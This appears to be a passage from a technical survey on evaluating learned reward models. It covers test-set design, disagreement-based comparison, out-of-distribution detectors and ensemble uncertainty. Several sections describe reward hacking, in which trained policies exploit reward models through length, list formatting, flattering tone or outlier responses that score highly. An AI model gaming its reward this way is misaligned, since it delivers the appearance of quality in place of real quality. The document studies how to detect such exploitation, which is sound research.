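Mixing requires an expert, and an expert from the old environment may be useless in the new one. Policies trained in Gleave and colleagues' first maze run into the wall in the second. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) gets a range of skill by varying the amount of planning instead. Its planner used between 1 and 50 rounds of planning and considered between 4 and 50 action sequences. This produced 200 trajectories, some nearly optimal and some barely better than random. But the planner used the true reward. A tester without access to the true reward could ask people to steer the robot, some carefully and some badly.

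The test also needs to include different kinds of failure. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that robot reward models learn mostly from successful demonstrations and artificial failures. It also reports that vision-language models detect a dropped object far more often than one delivered to the wrong place.

Ordinary attempts may contain few of the failures that matter. At the rate Luo and colleagues found, a tester would need roughly 300 failed attempts to collect 50 wrong-drawer failures. Having a person steer the robot to the wrong drawer 50 times would be quicker, but these staged mistakes may look different from the policy's own.

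### Prompts and responses

For a language model, prompts take the place of starting states, and they should come from the intended use. A company that plans to offer tax advice should test on the questions its customers ask, including the badly worded ones. Public benchmarks often reuse prompts from other tests, which developers may already have used to tune their models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took about 70% of its prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and checked all its prompts for overlap with 20 common evaluations. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from having to pick the best of four responses instead of two.

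The test responses should come from the model that the developers plan to train. Malik and colleagues scored eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and found that reward models slightly favour responses from the language model they were built from. A reward model may therefore score the developers' model differently from the models in a benchmark, which can affect the result of training.

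The mistakes in the responses should be natural as well. For the factual accuracy part of the benchmark, Malik and colleagues collected both ordinary responses and responses from models instructed to make subtle errors. Reward models had more trouble with the natural errors, so a test with only deliberate errors would make a reward look better than it is.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that a model's responses gradually drift during training, so even a perfect sample of its current responses covers only the start. To look a little further ahead, a tester can include the highest-scoring of many responses to each prompt and responses from models produced by earlier training runs.

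### Spending labels where reward models disagree

Prompts and responses are cheap, but human labels are expensive. On most pairs of responses, two decent reward models agree, and a label there does nothing to show which is better. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, look for the pairs on which they disagree most. (This is a different group from the one that studied the drawer robot.) They compared ten reward models as follows:

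1. They pooled prompts from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and other subjects. They rewrote the prompts into harder and more varied versions, so that the reward models were less likely to have seen them in training, and drew 1,000 at random.
2. For each prompt, they collected five responses from a pool of 20 language models.
3. Every reward model scored all 5,000 responses. Because reward models use different scales, the researchers rescaled each one's scores to run from 0 to 1.
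4. For every two reward models A and B, they looked for pairs of responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt with the largest discrepancy:

$$\left| [s_A(y_1) - s_A(y_2)] - [s_B(y_1) - s_B(y_2)] \right|$$

5. They kept the top ten pairs for each of the 45 match-ups, which makes 450 in all, and asked a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which response was better. A reward model won a point when it agreed with the judge and its opponent did not.
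6. They turned the wins into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model.

One of the prompts asked what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the shorter answer 0.907 and the longer one 0.319, a difference of 0.588. ArmoRM scored them 0.596 and 0.745, a difference of −0.149. The discrepancy between the two differences is 0.737. The judge preferred the longer answer, so this prompt counted in ArmoRM's favor.

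Labelling every pair of responses would have taken 10,000 judgements instead of 450. The ranking was also stable over five runs with different prompts and response models. It varied much more when the researchers picked ten random pairs for each match-up.

However, it looks very different from a benchmark ranking. The table adds RewardBench 2 scores for eight of the ten models. All but ArmoRM's come from Malik and colleagues. ArmoRM's comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced three of the other models.

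| Rank in competition | Reward model | Agreement with judge | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.6% | 75.8 |
| 2 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 76.7 |
| 3 | Reward-Model-Mistral-7B | 65.3% | |
| 4 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 73.9 |
| 5 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 48.3% | 66.5 |
| 6 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% | 73.1 |
| 7 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% | 78.4 |
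| 8 | Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large | 36.7% | |
| 9 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0% | 74.7 |
| 10 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 84.1 |

The model in last place has the highest benchmark score. Across the eight models with both figures, the rank correlation is about −0.3, which is hard to distinguish from no relationship with so few models. The last-placed model also does well across a wider set of benchmarks than RewardBench 2 alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that it averages 85.8 over seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model in the paper's comparison.

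An agreement of 24.9% means that the judge preferred the model's choice in about a quarter of its sharpest disagreements with the other reward models in this comparison. It doesn't mean that the model is wrong three times out of four in ordinary use. When two reward models prefer opposite responses, the judge agrees with exactly one of them, so the average across models is bound to be close to 50% (here it is 49.9%).

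Luo, Cao and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how robust the last-placed model is. Another possible explanation is that the judge prefers elaborate answers. Both lemming answers are factually correct, and the judge chose the fuller one. In most of the other published examples, it also preferred the more elaborate or more heavily formatted answer, while a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family preferred the plainer one. RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, has a hard section in which the worse response has the more elaborate style. The last-placed model scored 86.5% there, while a later version of the competition's winner scored 42.1%, which is worse than guessing. The competition may therefore have rewarded models that are easily influenced by style.

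There is some evidence, though, that the labels reflect more than taste. Three researchers judged 200 of the selected pairs, and their majority agreed with Claude on 94.5%, although people may like fuller answers too. Fine-tuning a reward model on 4,500 pairs selected and labelled in this way also raised its RewardBench 2 score from 56.8 to 59.9, with gains in mathematics and losses in safety. Luo, Cao and colleagues don't report results for 4,500 random pairs, so the selection may not have contributed to the gain.

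A tester can use the same method with one candidate reward and a few rivals, and with labels from the people whose preferences matter. But the method can't find errors that all the reward models share, because the models don't disagree there. The rescaling can also distort the selection, since a single extreme score squeezes a model's other scores together and makes its preferences look weak. And the selected pairs are unusual by design, so they don't show how often the reward will be right in its intended use.

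To estimate the learned reward's accuracy in the new environment, the tester needs a random sample of prompts from the intended use, with responses from the model that the developers will train. If the true accuracy is around 80%, about 250 labelled pairs are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. A random sample also includes some pairs on which all the reward models agree, and labelling these could reveal errors that the models share.

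## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Human labels are the expensive part of testing a reward model, but a tester often has thousands of prompts or camera images from the new environment before anyone has judged responses to them. Comparing these inputs with the reward model's training data costs little. A large difference is a reason to distrust the model's scores, although it doesn't prove them wrong.

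### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

Let x be an input, such as a prompt with two responses, and y the response that people prefer. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but people's preferences for any given input, p(y | x), stay the same. This happens when a cooking chatbot starts to receive tax questions. Under *concept shift*, p(y | x) itself changes. For example, the chatbot's users may start to want shorter answers, even if every prompt and response stays the same. The mirrored camera from the previous section is another example of concept shift, because the same image now means the opposite.

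Unlabelled inputs reveal only covariate shift. Suppose the residents of two towns ask the same questions and get the same answers, but people prefer the longer answer in 80% of pairs in one town and 20% in the other. A method that uses only the questions and answers has the same data for both towns, so it must give the same estimate of the reward's accuracy for both. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows more generally that no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data works for every kind of shift. A tester who takes a lack of alarms as evidence that the reward is still accurate is therefore assuming that people's preferences haven't changed.

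### Scores from the model's outputs

The simplest detectors use only the reward model's scores, so they work even when the tester can't look inside the model. For two responses that score r₀ and r₁, the *energy score* is

$$E = -\log(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1})$$

Energy-based detection comes from classification. A classifier outputs one number per class, which tends to be high when the input resembles that class's training examples. The energy is a single score computed from these numbers. If they are all low, the energy is high and the input is probably unfamiliar.

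LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on a reward model in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used a summary-scoring model from the OpenAssistant project and translated the prompts, the responses or both from English into French, German and Spanish. The table gives averages over the three languages.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC of energy score |
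|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1% |

*AUROC*, used earlier for the drawer robot, is here the probability that a detector gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen unfamiliar input than to a randomly chosen ordinary one, so random guessing would score 50%.

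*Calibration error* compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. Confidence here is the larger of the two probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula. LeVine and colleagues sort the predictions into ten bins by confidence and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N} \left| \text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m \right|$$

A bin with an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 65% has a gap of 20 points.

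The researchers also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. When they changed a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell as well, and the calibration error dropped below its value for unaltered English. This low error doesn't make the model trustworthy on scrambled text, because a model that is 50% confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated but useless. In practice, the problem is mildly unfamiliar responses, for which confidence falls too little to warn of the drop in accuracy. Translating the responses had roughly the same effect as changing each word with a probability of 15%.

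Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. Apparently the model judged the responses largely without regard to the prompt.

These figures come from a single reward model and three European languages, so they may not hold for current models. But this is still the standard way to evaluate a detector, and the results are still hard to interpret.

### How many alarms are false

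To use a detector, a tester has to choose a threshold. The *false-positive rate at 95% detection* is the share of ordinary inputs the detector flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. LeVine and colleagues report a rate of 71.5% for translated responses to English prompts.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 inputs in the new environment are unfamiliar, a base rate of 5%. The detector catches 475 of them but also flags about 6,790 of the 9,500 ordinary inputs, so 93% of the alarms are false. Even if the false-positive rate were 5%, half of the alarms would be false, because ordinary inputs outnumber unfamiliar ones 19 to 1.

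LeVine and colleagues don't state which inputs count as positive, however, and the literature uses both conventions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass, and reports the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. If 71.5% has this meaning, the detector flags 475 ordinary inputs and only 143 unfamiliar ones. About 77% of the alarms are then false, and the detector misses 357 of the 500 unfamiliar inputs. If unfamiliar inputs count as positive instead, the detector is still poor, but because it raises far too many alarms.

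### The per-prompt constant

The energy score has a deeper problem when the model is a Bradley–Terry reward model. Recall that adding a constant c to both scores for a prompt changes no preference. But it does change the energy:

$$-\log(e^{r_0 + c} + e^{r_1 + c}) = E - c$$

If a reward model scores two cooking answers 4 and 3, and two tax answers 1 and 0, it gives the higher-scoring answer in each pair a 73% chance of being preferred. The energy is −4.31 for the cooking answers and −1.31 for the tax answers, so a detector with its threshold at −2 would flag only the tax answers. If training had produced the opposite constants, the detector would flag only the cooking answers. In principle, a classifier's scores can also shift by a constant without changing its predicted probabilities. The energy score often works for classifiers anyway, so the constants that training produces may carry some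 information, though this isn't guaranteed.

The energy is also within 0.7 of the negative of the higher score. A response that exploits a loophole and scores 8 therefore gets an energy of about −8 and looks very familiar. Optimization favors high-scoring responses, and this detector passes them. Low scores make an input look unfamiliar, which may explain part of the result in the table. A French summary of an English text is arguably a worse summary, so a low score for it could reflect quality as much as unfamiliarity.

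Using the model's confidence instead removes the constant, because confidence depends only on the difference between the scores. LeVine and colleagues found that confidence detected scrambled text less well than the energy did. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain that one reason such scores fail for classifiers is that they measure uncertainty about the label, which is different from unfamiliarity. The same reason applies here, since two equally good answers to an ordinary question give a confidence near 50%.

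### Distances in the model's representation

A reward model turns each input into a long vector, called an internal representation, and its last layer computes the score from that vector. A tester with access to these vectors can measure how far a new input's vector lies from those of the training data.

A *nearest-neighbour* detector stores the training vectors and measures the distance from a new input's vector to, say, the tenth-closest of them. The tester first measures this distance for ordinary inputs left out of the stored set, then flags any new input whose distance is greater than 99% of theirs.

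The *Mahalanobis distance* needs only the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training vectors:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance, D, measures how far a vector is from the training mean, relative to how much the training data vary in each direction. Suppose the training vectors have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, with no correlation. A new vector 5 units from the mean has a distance of 0.5 in the first direction but 5 in the second. If the training vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. In two dimensions, only 1% of ordinary inputs have a D² above 9.2, so a vector with a distance of 5, and therefore a D² of 25, is a clear outlier.

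For a robot, the tester must also decide how to combine the distances along a trajectory. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance to screen simulated accidents and notes that averaging over time can dilute a short excursion. A robot that behaves normally for 99 steps and strangely for one can look normal on average, so the largest distance is worth checking too.

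All of these distances depend on what the network has learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Features unrelated to the shift also add noise to the distance. When they kept only the directions that best separated a particular set of new images from familiar ones, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others.

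One partial remedy is the *relative* Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a broad collection of ordinary text so that wording that is rare in general counts for less. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recommends treating both versions as signs of familiarity rather than as the model's confidence in its response.

### Detectors built for reward models

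Since 2025, researchers have built several detectors specifically for reward models. For some of these, they also report how often the reward is wrong on flagged inputs, which is the figure a tester most needs.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, look at single tokens, the word fragments that make up a language model's text. They train the reward model to predict both the reward and the next token in its own training data. They call a response unsupported if it contains a token that has zero probability given the text before it. In practice this needs a small cut-off, because a network's probabilities are never exactly zero. On pairs of supported responses, the reward model agreed with a stronger reference model 75.9% of the time, compared with only 58.1% on unsupported ones. The responses came from reinforcement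 learning runs, and the unsupported share grew during training, so a tester who measures it on the starting model will underestimate it.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, avoid the per-prompt constant by training a model that reads both responses together and outputs the difference in reward. Its last layer is a Gaussian process, which allows them to calculate an uncertainty

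$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}$$

where φ is a transformed version of the pair's internal vector and λ is a scaling factor. Σ here comes from one more pass over the training data and is small in the directions that those data cover well. An unusual pair therefore gets a u well above 1, while two equally good answers to an ordinary question do not.

Accuracy fell as the uncertainty u rose on both benchmarks. On RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger but slower judge, raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, while sending the same number at random raised it to 77.1%. On the hard cases, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 65.3%, against 59.1% with random choice. When only 11% of the pairs were sent, choosing by uncertainty made little difference on the hard cases (49.2% against 48.0%).

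Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal vector on typical responses. The network's prediction error is low on inputs like its training data and high on others, so they used it to detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained the network on a Llama model's unlabelled responses to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For each test question, they then sampled up to 512 responses and picked one by reward, by familiarity (the lowest prediction error) or by a combination of the two. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

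| Test questions | Reward, best number of responses | Reward, 512 responses | Familiarity, 512 | Both, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (other reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

With 512 responses to choose from, picking the most familiar one worked better on all three sets than picking the one with the highest reward. On BigBench-Hard, adding the reward to familiarity halved the accuracy compared with using familiarity alone.

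Some of this success may come from the answer format. In one of their examples, a long, wrong answer ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th once they subtracted the prediction error. The answer lacked the required final line, which typical responses have. Familiarity is a good sign of correctness when typical responses are mostly right, but subtracting the error would also penalize an unusually good answer. Making the small network more accurate didn't help, because it then predicted unfamiliar responses well too.

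Whether an outlier is a bad response also depends on the reward model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train theirs with an information bottleneck, a penalty that pushes it to discard whatever doesn't help predict preferences. They measure each response's Mahalanobis distance from the starting model's responses in the reward model's representation, and count it as an outlier if that distance has a probability below 1% under the chi-squared distribution. During reinforcement learning, responses that GPT-4 labelled as exploiting the reward (repetitive, off-topic or overcautious ones) had much larger distances than normal responses, across four language models and fifteen datasets. Outliers did not reliably mark such responses in the representation of a standard reward model. The share of outliers also stayed low early in training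 and then rose sharply. A tester who runs this check on the starting model's responses will find almost no outliers, because those responses define what counts as normal.

Abbas and colleagues had a language model generate examples of unfamiliar text. They trained a single extra layer on a frozen reward model to distinguish chat, where the reward model was 98.0% accurate, from reasoning, where it was 58.0% accurate. The layer classified 94.8% of inputs correctly with generated examples and 95.2% with real ones. But the researchers already knew from a benchmark that the reward model did badly on reasoning. A tester who doesn't know where the model does badly has to guess what the new inputs will look like, or collect some.

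### Comparing whole batches

Li and colleagues criticize detectors built without any data from the new environment. A tester who has a batch of new inputs is in a better position, because they can compare it directly with a batch of old ones. This comparison, called a *two-sample test*, can find changes that no single input shows. If tax questions rise from 5% to 30% of all prompts, each question is still familiar, but the batch is clearly different.

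One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train a classifier to tell the reward model's training inputs from new ones, then test it on inputs it hasn't seen. If both sets come from the same distribution, the classifier will be right about half the time. With 1,000 test inputs, half old and half new, the standard error is 1.6 points, so an accuracy of 56% is almost four standard errors above chance. Reading the inputs that the classifier most confidently labels as new often shows what has changed.

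*Maximum mean discrepancy* needs no training. It uses a kernel k, a function that is near 1 for similar inputs and near 0 for dissimilar ones, and compares similarity within the batches with similarity between them:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, z)]$$

where x and x′ are old inputs and z and z′ new ones. If the average similarity is 0.60 among old inputs, 0.50 among new ones and 0.45 between the two, the result is 0.20. To judge whether this is large, the tester mixes the batches, splits them at random and repeats the calculation 1,000 times. If only three of the random splits give 0.20 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

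A statistically significant difference may not matter. With enough inputs, either test will detect a change as minor as a new date format. Two inputs that differ in an important way may also have nearly the same internal vector, so the test is worth running on the raw text or another model's representation too. In the hardest cases Li and colleagues tested, even a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images could not clearly separate the features of the two groups.

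If the shift is purely a covariate shift, the tester can estimate the reward's accuracy on the new inputs from old labels alone. Suppose the reward is 60% accurate on tax questions and 90% on everything else. When tax questions make up 5% of the prompts, overall accuracy is 88.5%, and when they make up 30%, it is 81%. This calculation works only if the old labels cover every kind of input in the new batch and the new tax questions are like the old ones.

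### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong scores

A learned reward can still score an unfamiliar input correctly. In the feeding task, the reward that used the signed distance failed once the spoon was behind the person's head, but one that used the absolute distance would have scored those positions correctly. A detector based only on the spoon's position gives the same warning for both rewards.

A reward model can give wrong scores to inputs that resemble its training data. An attempt to open the wrong drawer looks much like an attempt to open the right one. Reward models lose accuracy on harder questions, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* notes, and a hard maths problem may use the same words as an easy one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a policy can exploit a feature such as a flattering tone while staying very close to the starting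 model.

How well an alarm predicts errors varies. In LeVine and colleagues' experiment, the reward model was wrong on 28% of English pairs and 34% of pairs with translated responses, so even a perfect detector of translation would have separated two groups with similar error rates. The gap was much larger in Dai and colleagues' experiment, with 24% errors on supported responses and 42% on unsupported ones.

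A tester can measure this gap for a new detector by labelling some pairs that it flags and some that it passes. With 100 labels in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points, which is small enough to detect an 18-point gap like Dai and colleagues' but not a 7-point gap like LeVine and colleagues'.

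## Using disagreement among several reward models

A tester can train several reward models for the same purpose, called an *ensemble*, and use them all to score behaviour from the new environment. Comparing the results gives evidence about the scores as well as about how familiar the inputs are. If two models rank a pair of responses in opposite orders, one of them must be wrong, which the tester can detect without any new human labels. Agreement doesn't prove the scores right, because the models may all be making the same mistake.

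### Training the members

The reward models in an ensemble must differ in some way, or they will make the same errors. To make each member, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copy a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with a random one that outputs a score, and fine-tune the whole network on human comparisons. They also vary the data by tossing a coin for each member and comparison to decide whether that member counts the comparison twice or not at all.

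All of these ensemble members still start from one pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each of them five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. A *finetune ensemble* contains five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, while each of the five in a *pretrain ensemble* comes from a different one.

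On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models also rated a pick more highly when they shared pretraining with the model that made it. An ensemble whose models differ only in finetuning will therefore tend to look more certain than it should.

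Most testers can't afford to pretrain five models, but they can start from existing language models by different developers. These models are less independent of each other than one might hope.

### Scores on one scale

Bradley–Terry training leaves a free constant for each prompt, and each ensemble member may have a different one. Suppose one member scores two answers 12 and 11, and another scores them 7 and 6. The second member's scores are five points lower, but both members score the first answer one point higher than the second. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that taking the minimum or median of such scores is meaningless. They add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which in this example would pull both members' scores towards 0.5 and −0.5. If the models are already trained, a tester can remove the constant by comparing only differences between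 responses to the same prompt.

In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and had them score responses from the four parts of RewardBench on a scale from 1 to 20. For each prompt, they computed the variance across the ten models of the accepted response's score and of the difference between the accepted and rejected responses' scores.

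| Dataset | Score, median variance | Lead, median variance | Lead, mean variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The models' leads vary less on reasoning than on chat, with typical standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.2, even though the raw scores make the models look less certain about reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues take this to mean that the models' preferences are much more consistent on reasoning. That is probably right, but if the average lead is only 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.1 is enough to reverse many preferences, so it's also worth counting how many models prefer each response.

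Reward models can also differ in how widely their scores spread, and the one with the widest spread dominates both the average and the disagreement. The usual remedy is to divide each model's scores by their standard deviation on a separate calibration set. Gleave and Irving instead use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each model's gap between two scores into a probability, then take the variance of the probabilities across models. This hides disagreement about large gaps, because gaps of 5 and 10 both become probabilities above 99%. Since optimization maximizes the score rather than the probability, a tester looking for runaway scores should measure disagreement on the gaps themselves.

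To set a threshold, the tester can measure disagreement on familiar pairs that no member saw in training and take the 95th percentile, which 5% of those pairs exceed. If 20% of pairs from the new environment exceed it, strong disagreement is four times as common there. The share of pairs above the threshold is much more reliable than the result for any one pair, because if the scores are Gaussian, a variance computed from five members has a standard error of about 70% of its value, and one computed from ten members has a standard error of about 47%.

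### Scarce data and divided labellers

A reward model's prediction for a pair can be uncertain because the training data contains few similar pairs (*epistemic* uncertainty) or because people disagree about which option is better (*aleatoric* uncertainty). More labels reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

An ensemble can separate the two. Let pᵢ be member i's probability that a person prefers the first response, and p̄ the average over members. Then

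$$\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p}) = \text{average of } p_i(1 - p_i) + \text{variance of } p_i$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about one person's choice. The first term on the right is the part the members predict from variation among people, and the second is the part from disagreement among the members. If five members all give 0.5, the total is 0.25 and the second term is zero, because every member predicts that people are split. If they give 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, the average is still 0.5 and the total still 0.25, but 0.145 comes from disagreement among the members. More labels would help in the second case but not the first, and a single model that outputs 0.5 can't distinguish the two.

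Some methods measure only the disagreement among people. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), a language model is prompted to represent a diverse population and give a range of scores, wider where people would disagree more. The researchers treat a range from a to b as a uniform distribution with variance (b − a)²/12, so a range from 40 to 70 gives a variance of 75. A high variance suggests that the developers must decide whose preferences count, not that the reward model lacks data. The same paper also uses the variance among ten trained reward models, which measures how much the models disagree, though both numbers are called reward uncertainty.

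### How well disagreement predicts error

Testing whether an ensemble's members disagree where the ensemble is wrong requires knowing the right answer. Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They trained ensembles on a smaller set of comparisons, with artificial labels drawn from those predictions, so they knew exactly how divided the simulated labellers were on each pair.

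Disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42. If the two follow a joint Gaussian distribution, a pair with above-median disagreement has above-median error about 58% of the time with three members and at most about 62% with 42, compared with 50% for guessing. Disagreement is therefore only a weak signal of error. The probabilities were well calibrated, which shows that a reward model's probabilities can match how often it errs even when disagreement within its ensemble doesn't identify which pairs it gets wrong.

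In a related experiment, Gleave and Irving selected 4,096 comparisons for training. Selecting those on which the ensemble disagreed most worked no better than selecting at random. They suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model. They tested only summaries, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but the later work on pretraining seeds supports their explanation.

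Disagreement and distance from the training data can also give conflicting results, so neither check can replace the other. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble of three reward models to score responses from three language models trained with different levels of caution. The most cautious model's responses were closest to the reward models' training data, but the ensemble disagreed about them most. This is weak evidence, because with only three conditions a perfect ordering like this arises by chance one time in six.

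### Errors that every member shares

Averaging five networks worked well in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid because the spurious high rewards differed from network to network. In language models, Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that the reward models in an ensemble shared. When they trained a model to be helpful with a pretrain ensemble as the reward, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human comparisons. In summarization, average length doubled. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Training on the individual members produced the same kinds of changes, so the members were all giving these responses high rewards.

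Their explanation is that ensembles represent uncertainty well for inputs near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it for inputs far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction. For instance, a slight preference for longer summaries in the data can become a large bonus for a summary longer than any in the training set.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out mathematically what agreement can hide. They write member j's score for response a to prompt x as

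$$r_j(x, a) = q(x, a) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, a)$$

where q is the true quality, b_j is the member's constant for the prompt, and e_j is an error that varies between responses. The errors, unlike the constant, can change which response scores highest. They consist of two parts: their average over the members, ē, and each member's deviation from that average. If the developers use the ensemble's mean score as the reward, the deviations cancel and ē remains. Disagreement contains only the deviations.

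Suppose there are J members, each with error variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two members is ρ. If the members also have the same constant for each prompt, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J}\,\bigl(1 + (J-1)\rho\bigr), \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{J}\right)(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$$

where D, the disagreement, is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. The two always add up to σ², so for a fixed σ² more of one means less of the other. The *effective size* is the number of independent members whose average would have the same error variance:

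$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

For five members with an error variance of 1, the formulas give these values:

| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Disagreement | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |

The ensemble whose members disagree two and a half times as much has less than a third of the error variance. Adding members to the correlated ensemble hardly helps, because its effective size can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67 independent members.

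This complicates the threshold, because a rise in disagreement shows that something has changed but not whether the average score has become less reliable. Suppose disagreement rises from 0.32 in the old environment, where the correlation between members' errors was ρ = 0.6, to 0.64 in the new one. If every member's error variance has doubled, the variance of the mean has also doubled, from 0.68 to 1.36. But if the variances are unchanged and the correlation has fallen to 0.2, the variance of the mean has dropped to 0.36.

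No cleverer statistic can solve this problem using the members' scores alone. Afrin and Shihab's proof takes only a few lines. Choose any function h(x, a) that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Now imagine a second world in which the true quality is q + h and every member's error is e_j − h. The scores are

$$(q + h) + b_j + (e_j - h) = q + b_j + e_j$$

which is exactly what they were before. Any calculation from the scores must give the same answer in both worlds, yet the average error differs by h. For example, if five members all give lists an extra point, their scores fit a world in which people like lists and a world in which people don't. To tell these worlds apart, a tester needs outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors arise.

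### What a search for high scores can exploit

The variance of the mean describes the error on a typical response, but optimization selects unusual ones. Afrin and Shihab study the simplest case, in which a program draws K responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest mean score. They assume that ē is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that large errors are no more likely than under a Gaussian distribution with some variance v. If ē is Gaussian, v is Var(ē).

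The selected response's error can't be larger than the largest of the K errors z₁, …, z_K. For any λ > 0, the sub-Gaussian assumption implies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k z_k\right] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda z_k}\right] \le \frac{\ln K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln K / v). The expected overstatement of the selected response's quality is therefore at most

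$$\bar{b}(x) + \sqrt{2v \ln K}$$

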